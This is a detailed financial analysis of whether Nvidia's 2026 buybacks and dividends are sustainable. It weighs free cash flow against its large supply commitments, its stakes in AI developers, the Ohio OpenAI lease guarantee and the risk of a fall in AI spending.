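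In the first half of fiscal 2026, Nvidia paid out 61% of its free cash flow and sold no bonds. In the same period a year later it paid out 65%, but its purchases of stakes in other companies, largely AI developers and others connected to Nvidia's products, had grown from $1.2 billion to $42.4 billion. These investments therefore explain the need to borrow better than the payouts do. Still, Nvidia chose to keep buying back shares at the same pace while it made them, and it could have borrowed less by buying back fewer shares.

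Some companies borrow for buybacks to raise earnings per share, but Nvidia had little to gain from this. At 5.5% interest and a 17% tax rate, borrowing would cost about 4.6% a year after tax, while Nvidia's annualized earnings per share were 4.3% of the second quarter's average purchase price. The gain would come only later, if profits grew, as with a buyback paid for from savings.

Nvidia had in effect moved some of its savings into other companies' shares. At the end of July it held $42.8 billion of equity securities that it could sell on public markets, up from $12.9 billion in January. It could sell some of these to pay for buybacks, but an AI downturn that reduced its cash flow would probably reduce their value too.

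### How much of the authorization Nvidia has used

Nvidia's buyback authorization grew by $230 billion between May and September 2026, but the company used about $41 billion of it between late April and late October.

| | Added | Used | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | | | $38.5 billion |
| May authorization | $80.0 billion | | $118.5 billion |
| Second quarter | | $19.5 billion | $99.0 billion |
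| September authorization, plus third-quarter purchases | $150.0 billion | $21.7 billion | $227.3 billion |

The amounts used from the authorizations are slightly smaller than the cash figures for buybacks, probably because of tax and settlement timing. If Nvidia uses its oldest authorizations first, it had spent only about $2.7 billion of May's $80 billion by 25 October. It could have made almost all of its purchases in the six months after April without the May announcement.

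When Nvidia added $150 billion to its buyback authorization in September, it still had at least $77 billion left, enough for more than three quarters at its recent pace. In previous summers, it had renewed the authorization with only about a quarter's worth of purchases left. Nvidia reported that the increase has no expiry date, and its size fits management's plan to spend the whole amount by January 2028. The remaining $227.3 billion is four times the cash and debt securities Nvidia held in July.

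Companies do not always finish the buyback programs they announce. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach studied 450 American programs from 1981 to 1990 for *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998). Companies did not have to publish their monthly purchases then, so the two estimated them in several ways. Within three years of the announcement, companies had bought an average of 74% to 82% of the announced shares, depending on the method. More than half completed their programs, but about a tenth bought less than 5% of the announced amount.

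If Nvidia followed that average, it would spend between $168 billion and $186 billion of the remaining $227.3 billion. It has exceeded the average before, using all of the $50 billion approved in August 2024 and, assuming again that the oldest money goes first, all of the $60 billion approved in August 2025. But those programs were much smaller, and Nvidia completed them while its cash flow was growing quickly.

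Stephens and Weisbach also found that companies bought back more shares when their cash flow was higher and after their share prices had fallen. Nvidia's lower share price in late 2026 gives it a reason to buy, but if the price fell because investors correctly expected weaker AI spending, Nvidia would soon have less cash to buy with. The study measured programs in shares, whereas Nvidia's authorization is in dollars, so a lower share price does not make the program easier to complete.

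### Figures to watch in the coming quarters

In the narrow sense, Nvidia will almost certainly fund its fiscal 2027 payouts itself. Free cash flow exceeded payouts by $40 billion over the first three quarters, so fourth-quarter payouts would have to exceed that quarter's free cash flow by more than that to reverse the result. A full fiscal year is the fairest period to judge by because it includes all four tax installments.

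Net cash, meaning the cash and debt securities Nvidia holds minus the debt it owes, is the best measure of whether it can also pay for its investments. Borrowing does not increase net cash, because the new debt offsets the money received. Nvidia's net cash fell from $41.2 billion in January 2026 to $23.2 billion in July. If it returns to about $41 billion by the end of the financial year, Nvidia will have paid for both its payouts and its investments with cash generated during the year. A further fall would mean it was still spending more than it brought in, even if free cash flow covered the payouts.

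Fourth-quarter receivables will show whether customers are still taking longer to pay. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the 14-week quarter. If receivables equal 64 days of sales, customers would owe about $85 billion at the end of the quarter. That would be only $4 billion more than in October, so much more of the quarter's profit should arrive as cash than in the previous two quarters. If receivables instead rose to $100 billion, they would equal about 75 days of sales, and Nvidia would be lending its customers more of the money it has promised to shareholders.

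## What else Nvidia's cash has to pay for

Nvidia puts research, supplies and investment in other companies ahead of payouts, and its obligations in these areas have grown much faster than its cash. At the end of July 2026, it held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities. Its quarterly filing listed $366 billion of commitments for future periods as of the same date, about three-quarters of them for components and manufacturing capacity.

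These obligations affect payouts in different ways. Nvidia usually recovers the cost of components within months, when it sells the finished systems. It may wait years to recover money it invests in other companies. Its guarantees cost nothing unless a customer defaults.

### Supply commitments

Nvidia has to order memory, processors and assembly work long before it sells a finished system. Its supply commitments, which oblige it to buy components and capacity in future periods, grew almost eightfold in a year while quarterly revenue doubled.

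| End of | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments as a multiple of quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

The first two commitment figures come from Boardroom Alpha and Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. The latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

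In May Kress gave analysts a larger figure for April, $145 billion of "total supply", which included inventory and prepayments as well as purchase commitments, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Inventory of about $25.8 billion accounts for nearly all of the difference from $119 billion. Comparing the $145 billion with July's $279 billion would understate the growth, because July's figure excludes $31.6 billion of inventory.

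Most of the $390 billion falls due by January 2029. The October schedule comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Financial year | Schedule in July | Schedule in October |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

The $203 billion for fiscal 2028 is close to the cost of sales implied by Nvidia's sales forecast. With revenue of about $741 billion and a gross margin of 72–73%, that cost would be about $204 billion. The comparison is inexact because cost of sales also includes warranties and some staff costs. But Nvidia seems to have ordered almost everything it needs to meet the forecast before the year has begun.

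If sales grow as planned, most of the commitments will not reduce the cash Nvidia has promised to shareholders, because free cash flow is what remains after Nvidia pays for components. But the timing could cause strain. Nvidia has $69 billion of supplies scheduled for the fourth quarter, while its forecast implies a cost of sales of about $37 billion. If all the supplies arrived on time, inventory would grow by about $32 billion, as much as Nvidia's total inventory in July. Suppliers usually allow some time to pay, so part of the bill would fall in fiscal 2028.

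When Nvidia prepays a supplier, it pays before delivery and records the payment as an asset until the parts arrive. The supplier can use the money to expand production. If Nvidia prepaid $10 billion of a $30 billion contract, its cash flow would fall by $10 billion immediately and it would owe the other $20 billion later. The total cost would be the same, but Nvidia would find it harder to get out of the contract.

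### What Nvidia owes if demand falls

Nvidia's agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria Nvidia sets. Nvidia can sometimes cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before placing a firm order, though changes may cost it money. In August it warned investors that it might be unable to reduce its commitments if demand was lower than expected. It did not say how much of the total it could cancel.

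When Nvidia no longer expects to need parts it has committed to buy, it records the loss immediately. At the end of July it had set aside $2.1 billion for such purchases, less than 1% of its supply commitments. That allowance depends on management's sales forecast and could grow quickly. For example, Nvidia took the $4.5 billion charge on chips for China in the same quarter as the export restriction that caused it. Colliander (2026) wrote in *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* that Nvidia's commitments had grown fortyfold in three years and that its auditor considered them the hardest item in the audit to judge.

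A rough calculation shows how far sales would have to fall before the commitments threatened payouts. It assumes that Nvidia must pay for all $203 billion of supplies in fiscal 2028, earns a 72.5% gross margin, spends $50 billion on operating expenses and pays 17% tax. It leaves out capital expenditure and changes in what customers owe.

| Fiscal 2028 revenue | Profit after tax | Supplies Nvidia would not need that year | Cash left |
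|---|---|---|---|
| $741 billion (forecast) | $404 billion | none | $404 billion |
| $424 billion (no growth) | $214 billion | $86 billion | $127 billion |
| $318 billion (25% fall) | $150 billion | $116 billion | $34 billion |
| $212 billion (50% fall) | $86 billion | $145 billion | −$59 billion |

With no growth, Nvidia could pay its $24 billion dividend and still have about $100 billion for buybacks or investment. After a 25% fall, it could pay the dividend but little else. After a 50% fall, it would be $59 billion short before paying any dividend, slightly more than it held in cash and debt securities in July.

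The real outcome could be better. Nvidia could probably delay some orders and use leftover memory later, and it would collect part of the $81 billion that customers owed in October. A 50% fall is also much worse than Nvidia's last two slumps, when quarterly revenue was at most 31% lower than a year earlier. But its margin would probably shrink in another slump, and its commitments are far larger now than they were in the last two.

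### Stakes in other companies

Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the first half of fiscal 2027 and another $16 billion in the third quarter. The nine-month total was $58 billion, up from $5 billion a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Nvidia’s private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. These purchases and payouts of $73.4 billion together exceeded free cash flow by about $18 billion, although Nvidia also sold some stakes.

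Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) reported that the holdings were worth $109.7 billion by 25 October. Of that, $65.5 billion was in private companies and $44.2 billion in public ones. At the end of July, Nvidia had committed to buy another $25 billion of stakes, $18 billion of it by January 2027, subject to conditions.

Nvidia's July accounts give only totals for these investments, not company names, so its announced deals are the best guide to its largest holdings. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Earlier that year it had agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel shares. In August 2026 it announced a $6 billion deal with Poolside, an AI coding startup, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s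 Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. UA.News also lists stakes in OpenAI, the AI developers Thinking Machines and Reflection, and the data center companies Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe, but doesn't give their sizes.

Gains on these stakes appear in profit because accounting rules require Nvidia to revalue its shares in public companies at the market price every quarter. It carries most private stakes at cost and revalues them when investors pay a different price for similar shares in the same company. If Nvidia paid $1 billion for shares at $10 each and the startup later sold similar shares at $15, Nvidia would record a $500 million gain without receiving any cash. About $20 billion of its $23.7 billion in first-half gains came from shares it still held.

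Private stakes can therefore look safer than they are. A struggling startup may put off selling new shares at a lower price, and Nvidia would keep the old value in its accounts until management decided to write it down. By July, Nvidia had recorded $9.1 billion of cumulative gains on its private stakes and only $250 million of losses.

Nvidia's shares in public companies were also hard to turn into cash. At the end of July, temporary restrictions prevented it from selling $36.9 billion of the $42.8 billion it held, leaving about $6 billion free to sell. More will become available as the restrictions expire.

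### Groq and Hugging Face

In late 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip startup Groq and hire its engineers, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. UA.News' summary of a CNBC report, *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, valued the Groq deal at $20 billion. Nvidia's accounts show that it owed $3.9 billion for the deal in January 2026, paid $2.9 billion in the second quarter and still owed just under $1.0 billion at the end of July. Nvidia classed the second-quarter payment as financing, so free cash flow excludes it.

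Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face after the July accounts, which adds to the commitments in them. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gives the price as $12.93 billion. If Nvidia pays entirely in cash, it will spend the equivalent of almost a quarter of the cash and debt securities it held in July.

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked how the deal would affect competition, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. If the government blocked the deal, Nvidia could spend most or all of the purchase price on other things, including buybacks.

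### Financing and guarantees for customers

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports a data center complex in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. Nvidia agreed in August to cover up to $105 billion of certain lease and power payments if OpenAI defaults. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

The guarantee takes effect in stages as SB Energy completes nine buildings with a combined capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia expects the first building to be ready in fiscal 2029. Its exposure will grow with each new building and shrink as OpenAI makes payments on its 20-year leases. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

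If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia might take over a lease, ask for a new tenant or start a sale. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse some losses, but it might be unable to pay if it had just missed its rent. Spread evenly over 20 years, $105 billion would be about $5.3 billion a year, which Nvidia could easily afford at its current cash flow. A demand for several years' payments at once would be much harder to meet.

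Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion to its maximum exposure.

The Ohio guarantee is the largest of several kinds of support and infrastructure spending.

| Obligation | July or August 2026 | October 2026 | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantee | $105 billion | $105 billion | If OpenAI defaults |
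| Other guarantees | $3.5 billion | $13 billion | If the customer or partner defaults |
| Agreements with neoclouds | $36 billion | $32 billion | If the neocloud has unsold capacity |
| Cloud services and data center leases | $74 billion | $102 billion | As it uses the services or leases the buildings |

Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by November, according to ABC Color. The cloud services and most of the leases are for its own research, including chip testing and AI models. But in July, the $74 billion included $20 billion of leases that Nvidia planned to transfer to other companies. If it can't find companies to take them in time, it will have to pay the rent itself.

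Under the neocloud agreements, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum portion of a data center's capacity, which helps the owner borrow to build it. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as the neocloud finds other customers, and Nvidia receives a share of rental revenue above the minimum. Kress told Fortune (2026) that "we're not making loans" and that independent lenders still assess every deal. That is accurate, but lenders can accept riskier deals because Nvidia bears part of the risk.

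Nvidia gives some investment-grade customers longer to pay, from 90 days to a year, which works like lending them money. Five direct customers accounted for 70% of the money Nvidia was owed at the end of July.

Nvidia is also working with investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone, on plans to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may cover part of the loss if a project's equipment turns out to be worth less than expected, but the plans were still preliminary in August.

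Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion in November, the sum of its supply commitments, neocloud agreements and guarantees. That figure is a poor measure of what Nvidia will spend because it includes guarantees that may never cost anything and leaves out $102 billion of cloud services and leases.

### Whether Nvidia should hold more cash before buying shares

Nvidia's defenders can cite these commitments as evidence that it still has productive uses for cash, since more memory lets it sell more systems and new data centers give customers somewhere to install them. The argument is strongest for components, which Nvidia sells within months at a high margin. The return on its stakes and guarantees depends on whether its customers succeed and how much of the money comes back as orders.

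A cautious shareholder could accept all of this and still want Nvidia to save more before it buys back shares. Its supply commitments rose from 1.9 times its cash and debt securities in January to 4.9 times in July. An AI downturn would also make many of its obligations more expensive at the same time. Nvidia could have unsold components, unused neocloud capacity, shareholdings that were losing value and a customer in default while its sales were shrinking.

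Nvidia said in August that it had enough liquidity for at least the next twelve months and the foreseeable future. Besides its cash, it had an unused program to issue up to $25 billion of commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. Only $1.0 billion of its $33.4 billion in debt was due within a year, and another $15 billion within five years. Nvidia does not face an immediate shortage, though investors might be reluctant to buy its commercial paper in a severe downturn.

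Nvidia could suspend the buyback as soon as orders weakened, though its supply contracts would remain in force. But management might notice the downturn too late. Finishing the buyback by January 2028 would take about $45 billion a quarter, so two quarters of purchases after demand fell would cost about $90 billion, far more than Nvidia held in cash and debt securities in July. The Ohio guarantee would begin to take effect only after that deadline, when Nvidia would already have spent the money.

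This is a much stronger reason for caution about the planned acceleration than about the payouts so far. Third-quarter buybacks of $22 billion were about half of that quarter's free cash flow. Doubling the pace would make sense if sales grew as forecast, but Nvidia would have little room for error unless it also built up its savings.

Nvidia could settle much of the argument by disclosing how much of its supply commitments it can cancel and at what cost. If it could cancel half of the $203 billion for fiscal 2028 for free, a 50% fall in revenue would leave it with $43 billion of cash instead of a $59 billion shortfall. It also matters whether Nvidia's memory contracts fix the price, because Nvidia would then overpay if the market price fell.

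To assess the guarantees, investors would need to know how quickly Nvidia must pay after a default and how much exposure it expects each year. A list of its largest stakes, with their cost and any limits on selling them, would show how much it could raise in an emergency. If management also published the minimum cash it intends to keep, shareholders could calculate the "excess" free cash flow it has promised them.

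## Whether the payouts show confidence in future AI spending

If AI spending fell, Nvidia could leave most of its $227.3 billion buyback authorization unused without owing anyone money. It could also cut the dividend, though the cut would be public. But suppliers could still demand payment for at least some of the $390 billion of components and capacity it has ordered. Managers who expected a slump would have the most reason to avoid obligations they couldn't escape, so those obligations are the best evidence of what they believe.

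| Measure | Amount | What Nvidia could do if AI spending fell | Evidence of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply commitments | $390 billion | Pay, or negotiate with suppliers | Strongest |
| Ohio guarantee | Up to $105 billion | Nothing, if OpenAI defaulted | Strong |
| Dividend | $24 billion a year | Cut it and accept the embarrassment | Modest |
| Buybacks already made | About $61 billion in nine months | Nothing, the cash is gone | Modest |
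| Unused authorization | $227.3 billion | Stop buying | Weakest |

The supply commitments equal about sixteen years of dividends at the current rate. Nvidia added $111 billion to them between July and October, far more than it paid shareholders in the first nine months of the year. They are weaker evidence of confidence in the distant future, because only $26 billion of the total falls in fiscal 2030 or later. Kress described the agreements in November as extending "through to the end of the decade", according to NDTV Profit.

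Nvidia also has much longer data center leases, which last about 15 years and start in fiscal 2028 and 2029, according to Jon Peddie Research, which says Nvidia plans to transfer them to other companies. Because of that plan, the leases are better evidence that Nvidia expects to find tenants than that it wants to use the buildings itself.

Managers can also be confident and wrong. The networking company Cisco ordered heavily from its suppliers during the internet boom, and in 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory after its customers stopped buying.

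### The cash flow the buyback plan needs

To meet the January 2028 deadline, Nvidia would pay out a little over $51 billion in each of five quarters, including about $45 billion in buybacks. Free cash flow has averaged about $38 billion a quarter so far in fiscal 2027. If it stayed at that level, it would fall about $68 billion short of the payouts over the five quarters.

Nvidia therefore needs revenue growth to fund the plan, but less than it forecasts. Revenue growth of 75% in fiscal 2028, as Nvidia forecasts, would bring free cash flow over the five quarters to about $326 billion, against $257 billion of payouts, assuming a 72.5% gross margin, $50 billion of operating expenses, a 17% tax rate and 69 cents of free cash flow per dollar of profit. Growth of about 36% would just cover the payouts, or about 51% if Nvidia also had to pay for components it no longer needed.

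Even with the forecast growth, Nvidia would have only about $69 billion left for buying stakes, making acquisitions and saving. It spent $58 billion on stakes alone in the first nine months of this year. To keep investing at that rate and finish the buyback on time, it would probably have to borrow again or sell some of its holdings.

The difference between the dividend and the buyback would be much clearer if cash flow fell. Free cash flow is about $152 billion a year at the nine-month rate, and the table shows what would happen if it halved to $76 billion.

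| Payouts | Yearly cost | Free cash flow left |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend only | $24 billion | $52 billion |
| Dividend and buybacks at the third-quarter pace | $112 billion | −$36 billion |
| Dividend and buybacks at the planned pace | $206 billion | −$130 billion |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that Nvidia needs little confidence in AI spending to promise the dividend and a good deal to promise the buyback timetable. However, the timetable is also the promise Nvidia could abandon most easily.

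The timetable rests on the same outlook as Nvidia's August forecast of 70% revenue growth for the following financial year. Nvidia had never made a year-ahead forecast before. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, reported that analysts had expected 44%. A forecast costs no cash, but managers had some reason to be careful because missing it by a wide margin would damage their credibility.

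### Customers' spending plans

About half of Nvidia's revenue comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and consumer internet companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Estimates of their capital expenditure, which goes mainly on data centers and the chips in them, rose quickly during 2026. In May Morgan Stanley expected $737 billion in 2026, up 78%, and $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key Context. By late August Nvidia's Colette Kress was citing nearly $800 billion and $1.3 trillion for the five largest spenders, according to FactSet. The two sets may cover different companies, and Nvidia has an incentive to cite high estimates.

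Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. At an annual rate, that is $240 billion, or about 30% of their expected 2026 spending. If hyperscalers spent $1.3 trillion and Nvidia kept the same share, it would receive about $390 billion, a little over half of the $741 billion revenue implied by its forecast for fiscal 2028. If they spent only the $1 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected in May, Nvidia would receive about $300 billion. Other things equal, its total revenue would then grow about 54% instead of 75%.

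Hyperscalers pay for most of this spending from their other businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. That makes them far safer customers than AI startups, but the spending has grown large enough to strain even their finances. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle also sold large amounts that autumn. Meta cut its buybacks from $13.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the third. Amazon had not bought back any shares since 2022.

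Some of the cash Nvidia pays its shareholders would therefore, in effect, once have gone to its customers' shareholders. This can continue as long as those shareholders expect AI to pay off. If they lost patience, hyperscalers could cut capital spending within a few quarters, although they would still have to finish some buildings and pay for chips already ordered.

The best argument that spending will last is the cloud companies' backlog, the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but not yet received. It rose from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion between August and November, according to AlphaSense. The later figure is nearly twice the capital expenditure expected for 2027. However, a backlog is only as reliable as the customers behind it, and Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog.

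### The circularity argument

Critics of Nvidia's circular financing argue that the company is partly paying for its own sales, and that the higher revenue supports its share price and helps it invest more. The AI developers it backs can also return Nvidia's money indirectly, by renting chips from a cloud company that buys them from Nvidia.

Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on Nvidia's systems. At a 75% gross margin, those systems cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to supply. Nvidia's revenue rises by $10 billion. Its free cash flow rises by $7.5 billion before tax, because that measure excludes the cost of the stake. But Nvidia has $2.5 billion less cash than before the deal. If it then pays half of the free cash flow to shareholders, its cash is down by $6.25 billion in total, and it holds a stake that may or may not be worth $10 billion.

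Purchases of stakes can therefore make payouts look easier to afford than they are, but they can't explain most of Nvidia's growth. In the first nine months of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's purchases equaled about 20% of its revenue. Even if every dollar had come back as a chip order in the same period, the remaining revenue would have been 59% higher than total revenue a year earlier. Much of the money probably took longer to return or was spent on salaries, buildings and other companies' equipment.

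This limit applies only to Nvidia's own cash. A guarantee can support a much larger sale without any payment from Nvidia, and an investment by Nvidia may persuade others to invest. A broader measure is the share of Nvidia's revenue that depends on the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In November, management expected these labs to provide about 15% of data center revenue this year, according to AlphaSense. That would be about $59 billion.

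The share will probably rise. In August, Kress expected labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to contribute roughly a quarter of its business next year, according to FactSet. A quarter of $741 billion is about $185 billion. If the two estimates cover the same companies, the labs would provide about $126 billion, or 40%, of the $318 billion in revenue that Nvidia expects to add in fiscal 2028. The estimates may not match exactly, since the November figure could leave out some chips that the labs rent through cloud companies.

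OpenAI is the largest single exposure Nvidia has described. Its existing and planned commitments to Nvidia total about 12 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by power use. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt is about $25 billion for Blackwell systems and $40 billion for the newer Vera Rubin systems, so the commitments could be worth $300 billion to $480 billion, mostly over several years. Nvidia also plans to provide credit support to another lab, which Kress did not name, for nearly 2 gigawatts.

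Lenders have noticed the risk. In July, investors learned that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centers. The price of five-year insurance against default on $10 million of Nvidia's debt then rose from $40,000 to $82,000 a year (40 to 82 basis points), according to a note by Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, quoted by Gerut. If lenders could recover 40% of their money after a default, the usual assumption, the higher price implies a default risk of about 1.4% a year. That is still low, and it probably overstates the actual risk because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking risk.

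Venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) noted that second-quarter sales to hyperscalers had grown 13% from the previous quarter, while data center sales to everyone else had grown 25%. He thought Nvidia was giving customers longer to pay, and investing in them, to finance the buyers who were making up for slower growth in sales to hyperscalers.

The investments fit this account better than the payment terms do, because Nvidia gave the longer terms to investment-grade customers, which would exclude most startups. Sales to hyperscalers also grew faster than other data center sales in the third quarter, 23% compared with 18%, reversing the earlier pattern. So far, Nvidia does not depend on weaker customers for all of its growth.

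### What customers earn from AI

Kress acknowledged in August that some people would call Nvidia's support for the labs circular financing. She replied that the labs' customers are real and that a shortage of computing power limits the labs' growth. On this view, Nvidia is helping young companies that lack the credit record to finance data centers themselves. She also said that investment-grade customers, or companies backed by one, would use the rest of the computing power Nvidia sells.

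The strongest support for this reply is Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October, according to AlphaSense. Most of that revenue comes from businesses and individuals who pay to use the models, so circular investment can't easily account for a total that large. But some of those businesses are startups that depend on investors' money.

Usage has also grown faster than prices have fallen. Developers pay for AI models by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. In November Nvidia's management said that token prices had dropped nearly 60% since May. Weekly token volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had risen 3.5-fold in three months. Even if OpenRouter's prices had fallen by the full 60% in those three months, spending there would have risen by about 40%. One marketplace is a small sample, but cheaper tokens do not appear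 to have reduced total spending.

These revenues are still small compared with the cost of the equipment. Hyperscalers' expected spending for 2026 and 2027 is about $2.1 trillion, or $420 billion a year if spread over five years, before electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic's entire revenue would cover about a fifth of that annual amount. Revenue from AI models doesn't need to cover all of it, because some of the spending supports advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and the buildings will last longer than five years. But it would still have to be several times Anthropic's current revenue.

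Huang was much more optimistic in August, telling analysts he had heard that data center investments now pay for themselves in less than a year. He also put the cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion. To do that, OpenAI's 12 gigawatts would have to bring in more than $700 billion a year after running costs, far more than any AI company has earned. Huang's claim may be true of some older chips on favorable contracts, but it can't be true of the whole industry.

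The other part of Nvidia's defense is that its customers have become more varied. Sales to governments, mostly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in a year. But many of the newer buyers also depend on investors. Kress told analysts that AI startups had raised more than $400 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such funding goes to computing. At that rate, about $280 billion of spending on computing would come from investors rather than users.

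Established companies outside the technology industry still buy little equipment for their own sites. In the year to July, automotive companies bought $8 billion and financial, manufacturing and health care companies bought $7 billion, together about 5% of Nvidia's revenue. Such companies also rent computing power from the cloud, so their total demand is larger, but selling to different types of buyers does not yet make Nvidia independent of the AI boom.

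Nvidia's claim that its risk is limited assumes it can move equipment from one customer to another. If one lab failed because a rival had better models, the rival would probably want its chips, but if all the labs earned too little, few other customers would take them. Nvidia's argument is therefore convincing for the failure of a single company but much weaker for a general fall in AI spending, which is the risk that matters most for its payouts.

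### The plan to raise $500 billion from outside investors

Nvidia wants other investors to pay for more of the labs' expansion. It hopes to raise more than $500 billion through what it calls compute financing platforms, with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR as partners. Nvidia said in August that the plans were subject to definitive agreements.

The partners would raise long-term money from institutions, typically including insurers and pension funds, and use it to finance AI infrastructure. The labs would use the equipment and pay for it over several years, at lower interest rates than they could get alone. Nvidia would receive its money when it sold the systems.

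At Huang's figure of $60 billion a gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for a little over 8 gigawatts of complete data centers. Nvidia's share, at $40 billion a gigawatt, would be about $330 billion. The actual amount would depend on which parts of a data center the platforms financed and how much more they borrowed.

The platforms could appeal to shareholders because they would let Nvidia sell to the labs while investing less of its own money. Nvidia would have more "excess" free cash flow to pay out, and its sales would be less circular in the narrow sense, because the money would come from outside Nvidia. The labs would still have to earn enough to pay, so the platforms would change who bears the risk without removing it.

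The final terms will determine how much risk moves from Nvidia to outside investors. Those investors will independently support Nvidia's view of AI demand if they accept most of the possible losses, but they will be lending mainly on Nvidia's credit if they insist that it absorb the first losses. For example, a promise to cover losses of up to 10% on $500 billion could cost Nvidia as much as $50 billion, about two years of dividends.

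### How a fall in AI spending would become visible

Chip rental prices would probably fall early if demand weakened, because some customers rent by the hour or month and can stop quickly. So far, these prices point to strong demand. By May, the price of renting an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, had risen 20% since January, according to FactSet. By November, some cloud companies had renewed multiyear contracts for chips of that generation at up to twice the original price, and rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

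Rising rents for old chips are good evidence that companies aren't buying equipment they don't use. They are weaker evidence about profits, since startups with plenty of venture capital can also bid up rents. Rents might also fall when new chips arrive, even if demand is healthy. It would be more worrying if rents fell while Nvidia still couldn't meet its orders, because that would suggest customers had ordered more than they needed.

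Nvidia could lose some orders before its sales suffered. In August, customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double next year to about $848 billion, but suppliers could not make enough for that. Customers could therefore cut their plans by about an eighth before Nvidia missed its $741 billion forecast. The true figure may be smaller, because buyers often order more than they need in a shortage and cancel the surplus once supplies improve.

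Customers' cash flow will matter more over the next two years than their announced plans. Hyperscalers could justify their spending if the operating cash left after paying for data centers started to rise while they kept building. AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI would need to pay for computing out of revenue instead of selling new shares. Both could fall short of that for some time and still survive if investors kept funding them, but Nvidia's cash flow would then depend on those investors' willingness to continue. Birmingham also warned that Nvidia had been raising prices by about 15% before customers knew what return they would earn on AI.

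The managers' confidence would be easier to judge in a downturn. In fiscal 2023 Nvidia spent more than twice its free cash flow on buybacks. That turned out well, but its supply commitments were then a small fraction of what they are now. If cash flow halved again, keeping the dividend would be weak evidence of confidence. Continuing to buy shares while honoring its supply contracts would be much stronger evidence, but it could leave Nvidia short of cash if its managers had misjudged how long the downturn would last.
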